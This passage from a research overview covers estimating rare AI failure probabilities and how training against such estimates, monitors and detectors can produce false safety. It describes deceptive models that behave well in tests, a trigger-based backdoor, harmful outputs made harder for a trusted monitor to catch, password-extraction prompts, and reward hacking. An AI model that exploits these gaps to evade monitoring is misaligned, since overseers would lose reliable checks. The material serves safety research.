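The other test case is the permanent of a square table of numbers. Each way of choosing one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product, and the permanent is the sum of these products. Different presumptions of independence give three quick estimates, one from the row totals, one from the column totals and one from the total of the whole table. Regression combines them accurately over tables with random Gaussian entries. But it gives a negative estimate for a three-by-three table with a single 1 and eight zeros, even though the permanent of a table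 without negative entries can't be negative. Multiplying the row estimate by the column estimate and dividing by the whole-table estimate avoids negative answers for such tables, but this formula isn't right on average over any natural population that the researchers know of.

They consider the choice of population perhaps the greatest limitation of accuracy, since it seems arbitrary. They conclude that accuracy can't replace the other two conditions, and they aren't satisfied with any version of the principle they have.

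### Coherent estimates can still be wrong

Even a perfectly coherent estimator could be badly wrong about p. Christiano and colleagues (2022) state that the estimates "need not be calibrated" and give an example. The twin-prime argument, applied to pairs of primes that differ by one, again predicts about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N, and infinitely many in total with probability 1. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. The probability of 1 allowed for chance in how the primes are distributed, but not for the possibility that someone would notice a connection between neighbouring numbers.

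Wu gives an example, due to Mark Xu, of an enormous error in estimating the number of completed Sudoku grids. A grid has 81 cells, and each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes must contain every digit from 1 to 9. If these 27 requirements were independent, the number of valid grids would be 9⁸¹ · (9!/9⁹)²⁷, or about 0.00003. If we instead start from grids whose boxes are all correct and treat the rows and columns as independent, the estimate is about 15,000. The true number is about 7 × 10²¹.

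The second estimate is too low partly because it counts requirements that follow from others. Three boxes side by side contain each digit three times, so if two of the rows that cross them are correct, the third must be too. The same is true of columns in stacked boxes. Only twelve of the eighteen requirements therefore need counting, which raises the estimate to about 3 × 10¹⁹, still more than two hundred times too low. Checking the estimate against what had been proved would have helped very little at the start, because a single completed grid proves only that the number is at least one.

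A valid argument can also move an estimate further from the truth. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and the estimate for their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 moves the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has doubled the error. This can happen by chance when arguments are chosen at random, but someone who picks the arguments can do it on purpose, for instance by calculating only the positive terms of a long sum. It isn't settled whether a good estimator should be expected to notice such selection.

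An incoherent estimate is evidence of a fault in the method, and reviewers can find that fault without knowing the true value. Reviewers also have to examine the arguments behind a coherent estimate, because it may still rest on a false assumption.

Engineers have had to judge such estimates for physical machines. In an appendix to the official 1986 report on the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman noted that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. The 24 successful flights before the accident couldn't show which estimate was right, because even at a risk of 1 in 100 there is a 79% chance of 24 flights without a loss. But there was a reference class of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that special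 care might bring the rate below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. By the end of the programme in 2011, two of 135 shuttle flights had ended in the loss of the vehicle and crew, or about 1 in 68. The probability of two or more losses in 135 flights is about 39% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, and about one in a million if it is 1 in 100,000.

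## How training against an estimate makes it unreliable

The tests and standards described so far apply to a model that existed before anyone estimated its risk. Once developers use p̂ to choose or train a model, a low p̂ may mean either that the model is safe or that they have found one whose risk the estimator understates. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. How unreliable the estimate becomes depends on whether developers use it to choose among finished models or to change a model's weights.

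### Choosing the model with the lowest estimate

Suppose a developer trains a thousand equally useful models, estimates the risk of each, and releases the one with the lowest estimate. That estimate is probably too low, even if the estimator errs equally often in each direction. The lowest estimate usually results partly from the model's low risk and partly from an error that understates that risk.

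Smith and Winkler (2006) gave this effect its name in *The optimizer's curse*, written for analysts who estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so whoever picks it should expect to be disappointed by that much. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected some of their simulated figures, but the disappointment still shrank as the true values moved further apart.

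For failure probabilities it is easier to work in powers of ten. Say that the thousand models have a typical risk of one in a million, that the logarithm (base ten) of the true risk varies between models with a standard deviation of 1, and that the estimator's error on the same scale is independent and also has a standard deviation of 1. Both are normally distributed. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The lowest of a thousand normal draws lies on average 3.24 standard deviations below the mean, so the winner's estimate is

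3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6 powers of ten below average.

The winner's estimate is about 4.6 powers of ten below average. True risk and error contribute equally to the spread of the estimates, so on average half of that gap comes from lower true risk and half from error. The winner's true risk is therefore about 2.3 powers of ten below average, or about 5 × 10⁻⁹, roughly 200 times higher than its estimate of about 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹.

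These spreads are realistic because they are close to those in Wu and Hilton's token tests on the four-layer model, both for the true risks and for the best method's errors.

The chosen model is still about 200 times safer than a typical candidate. With more candidates, both the benefit and the error grow. The estimate understates the risk about 12-fold for the best of ten models and about 2,700-fold for the best of a million, although that last model really is about 2,700 times safer than average.

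Estimating the winner's risk again with fresh samples would let the developer catch errors that came from sampling noise. But in Parulekar and Liu's tests the errors came mostly from the method, so a second estimate from the same method would probably repeat most of the first one's mistake.

### A calibrated estimate survives the choice

Smith and Winkler propose adjusting every estimate by Bayesian methods before choosing, which they call "disciplined skepticism". The statistics blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) describes their approach as hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This kind of analysis uses the estimates themselves to infer how much the true values vary. Here the variance of the thousand estimates is 2. If earlier tests showed that the error has a variance of 1, the remaining 1 must come from real differences in risk. The developer should therefore move each estimate halfway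 towards the average, measured in powers of ten.

That gives the winner a risk of about 5 × 10⁻⁹, the middle of the plausible range. A calibrated estimate has to match the average of p, which is higher because the plausible values extend further upwards than downwards on an ordinary scale. With these spreads the average is 3.8 times the middle value, so the calibrated estimate is about 1.9 × 10⁻⁸. The adjustment keeps the estimates in the same order, so the same model wins.

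The curse then disappears. Imagine many batches of a thousand candidates, all with the same thousand estimates. A developer who looks only at the estimates picks a candidate with the same estimate from every batch. If the estimates are calibrated, the average true risk of the chosen candidates equals that estimate, whether it is the lowest, the highest or any other.

The argument holds only if each estimate is right on average given all the others, which follows from ordinary calibration if the candidates are independent draws from the population. It also requires that the developer use no other information related to the errors. For example, if the developer also prefers the most capable models and the estimator tends to understate their risk, the chosen model will on average be riskier than estimated. Most importantly, the candidates have to come from the population on which the estimator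 is calibrated.

### Gradient descent leaves that population

Gradient descent on p̂ takes many thousands of small steps and can produce a model unlike any that testers used to check the estimator.

This invented example reuses the 3-SAT set-up, in which a model fails when a random assignment satisfies a formula. The formula starts out empty, so the model always fails. If the failing behaviour also improves the model's score on its ordinary task, the overall training objective improves most when the estimate p̂ falls while the behaviour remains.

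Training adds 100 clauses to the formula, one after another. Each has the form (x₁ or y or z), where x₁ is the same variable every time and y and z appear in no other clause. Half the time x₁ is true, which makes every clause true, and the model fails. When x₁ is false, each clause is true three times in four, depending on its own y and z. After k clauses, the true failure probability and the estimate that treats clauses as independent are

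p = ½ + ½ · (3/4)^k and p̂ = (7/8)^k.

| Clauses added | Independence estimate | True failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.766 | 0.781 |
| 10 | 0.263 | 0.528 |
| 30 | 0.018 | 0.5001 |
| 100 | 0.0000016 | just above 0.5 |

The estimate is accurate at the start. After about ten clauses the true probability has almost stopped falling, but each further clause still lowers the estimate by an eighth. At the end the estimate is 1.6 in a million, and the model fails on just over half its inputs. Another hundred clauses would lower the estimate to about 2.5 in a trillion and leave the true probability at one half.

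The estimator is still exactly calibrated over a natural population, the set of all formulas that differ from this one only in which entries have a "not". Over that set, p averages (7/8)¹⁰⁰, the same 1.6 in a million. Only about 1.6 of every 10³⁰ of these formulas have x₁ with the same sign in every clause, so they hardly affect the average, and a tester who checked a billion random formulas would almost certainly never see one.

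In the example, training leads to a shared variable because sharing preserves the behaviour that the ordinary task rewards. Lowering p̂ doesn't by itself favour sharing, since giving every clause three variables of its own would produce the same estimate, and the estimate would then be correct. Something similar could happen whenever reducing the real risk makes a model less useful and reducing only the estimate doesn't.

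A calculation with gradients shows how the same thing can happen gradually. Write ln p̂ = ln p + e, where e is the estimator's error on a logarithmic scale. Let a be the gradient of ln p with respect to the weights, and b the gradient of e. A small step of size η that lowers ln p̂ as fast as possible changes the two parts by

change in ln p = −η(a·a + a·b), change in e = −η(b·b + a·b).

A network has many weights, so if a and b are unrelated, they will be nearly perpendicular, and a·b will be close to zero. The apparent improvement then splits in proportion to the squared lengths of a and b. If the error is as sensitive to the weights as the true risk is, half of each step's improvement is false, much as half of the winner's low estimate was in the earlier example. The false share grows if training on the ordinary task also works against reducing p. Unlike selection from a batch, training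 is not limited by the number of candidates, so the false improvement can keep accumulating.

A refined estimator that considers one variable at a time would catch the shared variable. It calculates what happens when x₁ is true and when it is false, and returns the correct answer of about one half. If x₁ is replaced in every clause with the condition "exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is true", p hardly changes, because this condition also holds half the time. But fixing x₁ alone now gives no information, because the condition still depends on x₂, so the refined estimate returns to 1.6 in a million. An estimator that checks pairs of variables would catch this version but miss one that depends on whether an odd number of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are true. Each improved estimator still misses more complicated shared causes, which training can use.

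### Errors in the detector and the input distribution

Even if p̂ always equals p, training can lower p without making the model safer, because p depends on the failure detector C and the input distribution D.

Suppose C catches a harmful output one time in a million. Then

p = (rate of harmful outputs) × 10⁻⁶.

Training can lower this product, p, by making harmful outputs rarer or by making them harder for C to catch. If p falls a thousandfold, the model may still do as much harm as before, with C now catching one harmful output in a billion instead of one in a million. Xu replied in 2024 that a one-in-a-million chance of catching any particular catastrophe would probably be enough, but this depends on training not lowering that chance.

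The Alignment Research Center's default design for C is a weaker, trusted AI system that examines the stronger model's proposed actions. It would get more time to think, could question the stronger model and run experiments, and would flag anything it didn't understand. The Center's post describes two ways this could fail. A much smarter model might find catastrophic actions that C has no chance of recognizing. C might also raise false alarms, as image classifiers do when someone alters a picture in just the right way. If harmless models trigger false alarms more often than deceptive models slip up in training, p no longer separates the two, and training against it may mostly remove false alarms.

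A detector that reasons at length also makes p harder to estimate. A commenter on the 2024 post noted that if C runs a weaker model many times, the whole calculation has far more layers than M, so the estimator's approximations have more chances to introduce errors. Xu answered that the weaker model doesn't become unreliable as its reasoning gets longer, so something must keep the reasoning stable, and the estimator would have to capture that. Another commenter doubted that any of the proposed methods could. A useful detector will often note some warning signs, think further and conclude that an action is safe. To give a low p̂, an estimator has to follow the detector through many steps, each of which picks a single word, and work out that the reasoning almost always ends that way. Xu thought this was probably not much harder than handling one pass through the network, which he already expected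 to be very hard.

The input distribution allows a different kind of false improvement. In a post on estimating low probabilities, former ARC researcher David Matolcsi describes a model that behaves catastrophically if a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together with probability (2/10,000)³, or 8 × 10⁻¹². But people who write unkind prompts may well write untrue ones too. An estimator can't find that correlation by examining the model, because it is a fact about the world.

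Suppose the model in his example at first fails on any extremely unkind prompt, which is two in 10,000 prompts. Training then narrows the trigger until the model fails only on prompts with all three properties. Under a D that treats the properties as independent, p falls by a factor of 25 million. But if in reality the same few prompts have all three properties, the model fails as often as before.

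Other triggers are very rare in any D that a tester can write down. Matolcsi discusses the old example of a model that plans to misbehave when it sees the factors of RSA-2048. A distribution that fills in the factors at random will include the right ones with a probability below 10⁻³⁰⁰. Even a perfect estimate of that probability would be negligible compared with every other source of failure, and he expects that training against it would not change the model's plan. He adds that it is very hard to describe a distribution in which every sample looks realistic, and harder still to predict which such distribution would make the model misbehave.

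ARC plans to train the model on whichever distribution makes p̂ highest. Searching for that distribution creates an optimizer's curse, because it favours distributions on which the estimator overstates the risk. Training the model then has the opposite effect, favouring weights for which the estimator understates the risk. The two errors don't necessarily cancel, because they may concern different failures.

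Matolcsi still thinks it could be useful to train models to lower p̂, even without taking it as the actual probability of failure. This might improve on ordinary adversarial training even with much simpler tools than ARC hopes for. But he says ARC's more ambitious plan requires a reliable estimate, because training against an unreliable one could lead to "dangerous Goodharting".

### Using what the training process used

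In a post, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) grants that a guess suited to random formulas can be very bad for a formula selected by training. But ARC argues that there is also more to know about a selected formula. Training used that information to select the formula and needed only a feasible amount of computation, so it should be feasible for an estimator to get the same information. The estimator would start by treating the weights as random and revise its estimate as training changes them.

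In the invented example, a record of training would show that the same variable went into every clause. An estimator with that record can consider the two values of x₁ separately and get p right. It can do the same if the shared condition depends on ten variables, because it doesn't have to search through every group of ten. A real training record is much harder to use, since it consists of small changes to a huge number of weights, with no list of clauses.

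The answer also depends on keeping the estimator up to date. Xu hoped the estimator could safely treat correlations as random if training didn't select them, because M's behaviour shouldn't depend on their exact values. That reason no longer holds when M is trained against p̂. If the estimator treats a correlation as random, changing that correlation can lower p without lowering p̂. p̂'s other inputs can also fall while the correlation keeps p high, as it did with x₁. The estimator has to detect each such correlation as training begins to use it.

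In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Mike Winer of ARC gives a further reason to watch training instead of inspecting the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that programs can be scrambled by a method called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two equally long programs always give the same outputs, nobody can feasibly tell which one a scrambled version came from. Winer argues that if an adversary could scramble a model's weights this way, analysing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. An observer who had watched the model's structure form during training might still know about it.

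### The matching sampling principle

ARC's *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 post by Neyman and colleagues, states this hope as a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is roughly that for any kind of network, there is an estimator that, given a suitable explanation of the network's structure, is at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. The explanation can be about as large as the network and doesn't have to be understandable to people.

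The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term that ARC hasn't defined formally. Informally, it should never assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose a model outputs 0 or 1, a rough analysis suggests an average close to zero, and the model outputs 1 on all hundred inputs that somebody tries. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would record a 1 for each of those hundred inputs and leave its estimate for the others unchanged, unless it had an explanation of why the model should output 1 on them too. This rule is meant to handle models that behave well in tests and badly elsewhere.

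Sampling has an apparent advantage over such an estimator because it can detect a pattern without explaining it, but Neyman and colleagues argue that the pattern must have some explanation that the estimator can use. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits might output 1 on 49% of inputs when a rough analysis predicts 50%. The cause might be that only ten of the bits affect the output, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. The explanation then only needs to identify those ten bits. The estimator can try all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer, whereas a sampler needs about 10,000 runs just to notice the difference.

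An explanation could succeed trivially by containing the answer. To prevent this, the conjecture splits each input into a context c and a remainder x, and the estimator has to estimate the average output over x for a randomly chosen c. A short explanation can't contain the answer for every possible c.

The version that matters for training is called "train and explain". A training algorithm T takes a string of random choices s, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, and produces the weights T(s). An explaining algorithm E takes the same s and produces an explanation E(s), in at most a constant multiple of the time that training takes. Write G for the resulting estimate, m for the true average output, and N for the number of runs that a sampler could make in the same time. The conjecture requires that

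E[(G − m)²] ≤ E[Var(output)] / N,

where both averages are over s and c, and Var is the variance of the output over x. The right-hand side is the average squared error of a sampler.

E needs s because it has to follow what training did. Neyman and colleagues consider a training algorithm that tries many random sets of weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by pure chance. This is another case of the optimizer's curse, and nothing in the structure of the weights would explain the high average. E can track the search and report that the weights are unlucky, but it can't give a short proof, so the estimator has to accept the report without checking it. If the estimator couldn't rely on such reports, they would allow it to run longer by a factor of the number of weights, which they don't expect to be practical. Running E alongside T might double the compute needed for training,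 which they consider well worth it to avoid catastrophe.

The conjecture allows errors much larger than the probability of a rare failure. If the output is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, its variance is about p. With p at one in a billion and N at a million, the permitted typical error is √(10⁻⁹/10⁶), or about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is 30 times p. An estimator that always answered zero would meet that standard. ARC expects an estimator that matches sampling on every network to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because trained networks have more structure to exploit. Useful estimates of rare failures depend on this further expectation, which isn't part of the conjecture.

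ARC's plan also needs an explainer that stays accurate while developers train against its estimate, and the conjecture as stated doesn't guarantee one. Under the conjecture, every training algorithm T has a suitable explainer E. But an algorithm that lowers p̂ must already use some explainer, E₁, to compute p̂, and the suitable explainer for that algorithm might be a different one, E₂. Developers could use E₂ to check the finished model, but if they trained against E₂'s estimate, they would have a new algorithm, which might require a third explainer, E₃.

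### What nobody has proved for trained networks

The strongest result so far is the theorem on wide random networks, whose weights have not been selected by training. Wu and colleagues now state the general conjecture only for estimators that are given the training trajectory, or whatever other process selected the weights. They still call it bold, since it would imply, for example, that one could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and each network's strategy, without having them play. They leave open the cases of trained networks and networks chosen by an adversary.

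ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the task to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, since all training starts from them. The inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder, would update the explanation after each step of gradient descent. Cumulant propagation works on random networks because the low-order cumulants contain most of what matters. In a trained network, particular high-order cumulants can become important, and the explanation would have to identify them. One idea is to describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical random draw, though ARC doesn't think this works quite as stated.

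In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress on one partly trained case, a network with a very wide hidden layer in which gradient descent sets only the second layer of weights. The team stores extra coefficients in the explanation and believes that an explainer could learn them during training. Computing an estimate from these coefficients requires summing an infinite series. The team could approximate the sum by brute force when the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but was still looking for an efficient method for less extreme sizes.

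ARC's *AlgZoo* presents models that researchers have yet to interpret even though they have fewer than 1,500 parameters. Not everyone is clear on what information an estimator is supposed to have, either. ARC staff often say that it needs to know only as much as gradient descent "knows", but Matolcsi writes that he still couldn't explain this idea after a year of trying to understand it at ARC.

Winer also writes that ARC doesn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", referring to the work on finding structure and turning it into advice for an estimator. He thinks good toy examples would be a huge win for this part of the agenda, and that continued failure would be a serious warning sign.

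## Experiments in which models were trained on estimates

Researchers have trained small models on estimates. In most of these experiments they could also measure the true value, so they could tell whether the model had improved or only the estimate had.

### Raising a calculated accuracy

A classifier's failure probability is one minus its accuracy, which is the chance that it gives the right answer on a random input. Like a sampled failure rate, accuracy measured on a fixed batch of inputs almost always has a gradient of zero. Developers therefore normally train on cross-entropy instead, which is the average of −log q, where q is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. But cross-entropy also falls when the model becomes more confident of answers it already gets right, or slightly less wrong on inputs it will fail anyway. A small network may use much of its capacity on such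 changes.

In his thesis, Gabriel Wu instead trained networks on a calculated estimate of their accuracy. Each network reads a list of n numbers drawn from a standard bell curve and has to output the position of the second largest. For the list 0.2, 1.5, −0.5, 0.8, the right answer is 4. The networks are recurrent, meaning they read one number at a time and use the same weights at each step to update d internal values. The largest has only 90 weights. None is big enough to do the task perfectly, so the choice of training objective can affect the final accuracy.

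For lists of three numbers, Wu could calculate the accuracy exactly. Each internal value goes through a ReLU, which is on for positive inputs and off for negative ones. For a fixed pattern of on and off ReLUs, the network is linear, and the inputs that produce the pattern and get the right answer form flat-sided cones with their tips at the origin. Because the input distribution is the same in every direction, the probability that an input falls in a cone is the share of a sphere's surface that the cone covers. A classical theorem gives this share from the angles at the corners of the covered region. With three numbers and three internal values, there are 2⁹ patterns and six choices for the largest and second-largest numbers, so the accuracy is a sum over 3,072 cones.

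Gradient ascent on this exact accuracy raised it from 83.8% to 85.4% in a network that training on cross-entropy could no longer improve. But training was unstable, and with further steps the accuracy fell to 83.1% before slowly recovering.

For a network with two internal values, the same procedure barely raised accuracy, from 42.52% to 42.58%. This network often output only zeros, and Wu had been giving it partial credit for the resulting ties. When he counted ties as failures and trained on that stricter accuracy, the network reached 46.2%, whether or not ties received partial credit. Training on the exact accuracy he wanted to improve had worked less well than training on a different one, because gradient descent easily gets stuck in networks this small.

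Longer lists require an estimate, because eight numbers and six internal values would give about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ cones, and there is no known general formula for their sizes in higher dimensions. Wu's estimator, Gaussian Mixture Half-space Pruning, starts with one bell curve over inputs for each choice of which numbers are largest and second-largest. At each ReLU, it cuts every bell curve into the part where the ReLU is on and the part where it is off. It calculates the probability of each part, then replaces the part with a bell curve that has the same mean and covariance. Since this doubles the number of curves at every ReLU, the estimator keeps only the 10,000 most probable ones and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. Finally, it calculates the chance that the right answer gets the highest score under each remaining curve.

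The replacement step causes errors. Suppose we ask for the chance that a standard normal number is both above and below zero, which is impossible. The first cut has probability 0.5 and leaves half a bell curve, with mean 0.80 and standard deviation 0.60. A full bell curve with that mean and standard deviation is below zero 9.3% of the time, so the method returns 0.5 × 0.093, or about 4.6%.

To compare objectives, Wu trained five networks of each size on cross-entropy until they stopped improving, kept the most accurate, and continued training copies of it on each of the other objectives. He checked true accuracy by running the networks on random inputs, which is easy when failures are common. The starting networks were wrong on between 14% and 71% of inputs, and a million runs are enough to estimate such a rate with a standard error of at most 0.05 percentage points.

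The table shows the change in true accuracy, in percentage points. The first figure in each cell is the result of training on the calculated estimate. The second is the result of training on samples with a smoothed version of accuracy that rises steeply but continuously as an answer goes from wrong to right.

| Length of list | 3 internal values | 4 internal values | 5 internal values | 6 internal values |
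|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1.98 / +0.74 | +1.86 / +2.76 | −0.08 / +1.63 | −0.68 / +0.80 |
| 5 | +0.85 / +1.07 | +3.34 / +4.06 | −3.07 / +0.17 | −1.91 / +3.61 |
| 6 | +0.29 / −0.40 | +0.67 / +1.70 | +2.45 / +3.71 | +1.27 / +3.68 |
| 8 | −1.06 / −1.90 | +1.06 / +1.53 | +1.14 / +1.55 | +0.17 / +1.55 |

Training on the estimate made 11 of the 16 networks more accurate and the other five less accurate, by as much as three points. The average change was +0.5 points. A developer who couldn't measure accuracy would have had no direct way to tell which five had got worse. Training on the smoothed score improved 14 networks, with an average change of +1.6 points, and gave better results than training on the estimate for 13.

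An estimate can be a good training target even if its value is badly off. For the network with four numbers and three internal values, the estimate was too low by many percentage points throughout training, but the true accuracy followed a curve of nearly the same shape and rose by two points. Training depends on whether the estimate and the true value change together when the weights change. An estimator could pass a test on fixed models and still fail at this, because such a test checks only the values.

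Wu also tried keeping fewer bell curves, which made the estimate a worse guide. He attributes this to training favouring accuracy in the largest regions of input space at the expense of the smaller ones. The estimator discards those smaller regions, so the accuracy lost there doesn't lower the estimate.

The method depends on special features of this task and needs a formula for the input distribution, which does not exist for photographs of cats. Wu suggests training a second network to turn random noise into labelled pictures and treating its output as the input distribution. The estimator would then have to follow the calculation through both networks, and the result would apply to real photographs only to the extent that the generated ones resemble them.

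### Distillation without samples

Developers can also train models on estimates from cumulant propagation. According to Wu and colleagues, Fischer and colleagues did this in 2022 with small networks, on tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits. They passed statistical summaries of each class of image through the network, mainly using covariance propagation, instead of feeding in the images one by one.

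ARC's own experiment is a case of distillation, in which a student network learns to copy a teacher. The teacher has random weights and four hidden layers of 16 units each, and the student has four hidden layers of 8. The loss is the average squared difference between their outputs over Gaussian inputs. To estimate it, the team treats the two networks as a single network with two unconnected halves that receive the same input. Covariance propagation gives the means, variances and covariances of the outputs, and for a teacher output A and the matching student output B,

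E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

This formula becomes more sensitive to errors as the student improves, because the loss shrinks and the same error becomes a larger share of it. Suppose that A and B have equal means, each has variance 0.23, and their estimated covariance is 0.20. The estimated loss is 0.06. If the true covariance is 0.19, the true loss is 0.08, so a 5% error in the covariance makes the estimated loss a quarter too low.

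Wu and colleagues compared this with ordinary training on batches of 36 random inputs, which takes about as much computation per step. After 256 steps, the student had learned something about the teacher under both methods, but training on the estimate was slightly less efficient. The team could check the estimate by sampling the true loss during the same run. They suggest that sampling may have an advantage because its errors are random and partly cancel over many steps. The calculated estimate has no random error, but its bias can repeatedly push the weights in the same wrong direction.

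They don't expect the method to work for an entire training run, because its guarantees cover only untrained networks. In this experiment, the teacher stayed random and the student was trained for only 256 steps from a random start.

The loss was also an average over ordinary inputs and included no rare failure. Wu and colleagues hope to use the method on losses that depend heavily on a rare, dangerous event, but they didn't test this.

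### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum use tail extrapolation, which predicts the worst risk score in a large deployment from the ten highest in a small sample. They train the model to reduce the gap between the predicted worst scores and the actual worst scores in a larger sample, which makes the forecast more accurate rather than simply lower.

Their method starts from an analysis of where that gap comes from:

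forecast − actual worst score ≈ rank term + curvature term − occupancy term.

The rank term is the method's built-in bias toward forecasting too high, which remains even when the tail is perfectly straight. Suppose every tenfold increase in the number of inputs raises the one-in-n score (the score that one input in n exceeds) by one unit. For a deployment 100 times the size of the sample, the forecast will be about 0.66 units too high on average. Schwarzer and Niekum confirmed the size of this bias with a million simulated forecasts at each of several deployment sizes. Training can shrink the bias only by bringing the highest scores closer together.

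The curvature term comes from any bend in the tail, which training can straighten. The occupancy term appears when the sample contains none of some rare, dangerous kind of input and the deployment contains at least one. If such inputs make up a share ε of the total, the chance of this is about

e^(−Mε) · (1 − e^(−Nε)),

where M is the size of the sample and N the size of the deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum chose their numbers to make this likely. In both of their experiments the sample contained about 0.15 dangerous inputs on average and the deployment about three, so the forecast missed the danger roughly 82% of the time.

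The training loss is a weighted sum of squared forecast errors,

L = Σ wⱼ · (forecastⱼ − actualⱼ)²,

over the worst score, the second worst and so on. The weights make each tenfold range of deployment sizes count equally.

This loss does not favour low risk, and Schwarzer and Niekum found that the plain version often made models predictable by making them riskier. Because of the rank term, the forecast tends to be higher than the actual worst score, and training can close the gap by raising the actual score. If the forecast is too low, training can instead raise the scores in the sample, which lifts the line. In one illustrative run, the model had to keep a password secret. Before training, the forecast for the worst prompt corresponded to a 35% chance of revealing the password, while the actual figure was 93%. After training, the forecast was much more accurate, at 97.8%, but the actual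 figure had risen slightly, to 98.3%.

They prevent this with a mask, a rule that removes every part of the gradient that would raise any input's risk score. Training may lower an actual score that is above the forecast, but must leave a score below the forecast unchanged. Scores in the sample can change the line's slope as well as its height, so the researchers derived a formula for identifying which of these scores training can lower while also reducing the forecast error.

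Keeping the same inputs in the small sample throughout training caused another problem. The model learned to give higher scores to those inputs and left the others' scores unchanged, which made the training forecasts accurate without improving forecasts on new data. Randomly dividing the inputs again at every step fixed this.

The first experiment was a password game with Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with about 600 million parameters. The model's instructions contained a one-word password and told the model never to reveal it. The researchers computed a risk score from the probability that the model's next word would be the password, which they could measure exactly. For each password, they made 1,864 prompts from four families of hand-crafted tricks, and six with a nonsense-like ending that a search program had optimized to extract the password. They trained on 33 passwords and tested on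 seven others. Each small sample had 44 prompts, and each deployment set had 891. They repeated the experiment ten times.

The researchers compared their method with two simpler ones. Calibration leaves the model unchanged and corrects its forecasts with a straight-line formula fitted to the training passwords. Direct training lowers the leak probability on the same prompts without using the forecast. The second experiment makes the same comparisons with a small network that moves through an 8 × 8 grid. The network can see the traps in the grid and has to reach a goal without stepping on them. Most layouts have no traps, but about one in 650 is full of them. The risk score is regret, which is how far the network's expected reward falls below the best possible, and the researchers can again calculate it exactly.

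The table shows how many times smaller the squared error of the forecast for the worst held-out case became.

| Method | Password game | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration only | under 20 | 6 |
| Direct training | under 20 | 15 |
| Direct training and calibration | under 20 | 26 |
| Forecast training | about 60 | 14 |
| Forecast training and calibration | about 75 | 52 |

In the password game, forecast training reduced the typical error in the forecast for the worst prompt from a factor of about 57 to a factor of less than two. Forecast training and direct training both lowered the leak probability on that prompt by about 40 powers of ten, but forecast training changed the model's predictions on ordinary user prompts less than a hundredth as much as direct training did. In the gridworld, worst-case regret fell by a factor of 3.5 with forecast training and 2.6 with direct training. Simply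 making the network safer improved the forecast there about as much as training on the forecast error did, until calibration was added to both.

The drop of 40 powers of ten was measured on prompts that the search program had optimized against the original model, so it shows resistance only to attacks like those in training. An attacker who ran a new search against the trained model might do much better.

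The forecasting gain was also far smaller on a larger model. In three runs with Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters, forecast training reduced the squared error by a factor of only 1.4. The typical error fell from a factor of about 12 to about 9. The gain was smaller partly because the larger model's forecasts were better to begin with, but its error after training was also much higher than the small model's. Schwarzer and Niekum couldn't tell from this experiment why the two models differed.

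A more basic limit is that the loss includes the actual scores from the larger sample, so the researchers needed true values during training as well as afterwards. They wouldn't have those values for a failure too rare to appear in any feasible sample. The experiment therefore shows that training can make a forecast more reliable when true values are available to train on.

None of these experiments trained a large model to lower its own estimated failure probability. The 8-billion-parameter model was trained on forecast error, and the networks that ARC and Gabriel Wu trained on calculated estimates had fewer than 500 weights each.

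### Reward models pushed too far

The best-measured example of a similar problem comes from training chatbots. People can't judge every answer a chatbot gives in training, so developers first train a reward model to predict human judgments, usually from pairs of answers that people have compared. They then train the chatbot to get high predicted rewards, which means training it against a learned estimate of answer quality.

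Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in 2022. They replaced the human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model, whose scores they defined as the true reward. They trained proxy reward models to imitate it, then optimized language models against the proxies. Because the gold model could score any answer, they could track the true reward throughout training.

They plotted the gold reward against the Kullback–Leibler divergence K, which measures how far the trained model's outputs have moved from those of the original. Choosing the best of ten answers by proxy score gives a K of about 1.4, and choosing the best of a thousand gives about 5.9. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarizes the result by saying that the gold reward at first rises like √K and then declines. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says that the gap between the proxy and gold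 rewards grows regularly enough for simple formulas to describe it.

In an invented example with this shape, the proxy reward is √K and the gold reward is √K · (1 − 0.1√K). At K = 1 they are almost equal, with the proxy at 1 and the gold reward at 0.9. The gold reward peaks at 2.5 when K = 25, where the proxy is 5. By K = 100 the proxy has doubled to 10, but the gold reward is back to zero, so the model is no better than before training. Because the proxy rises throughout, it can't be used to locate the gold reward's peak.

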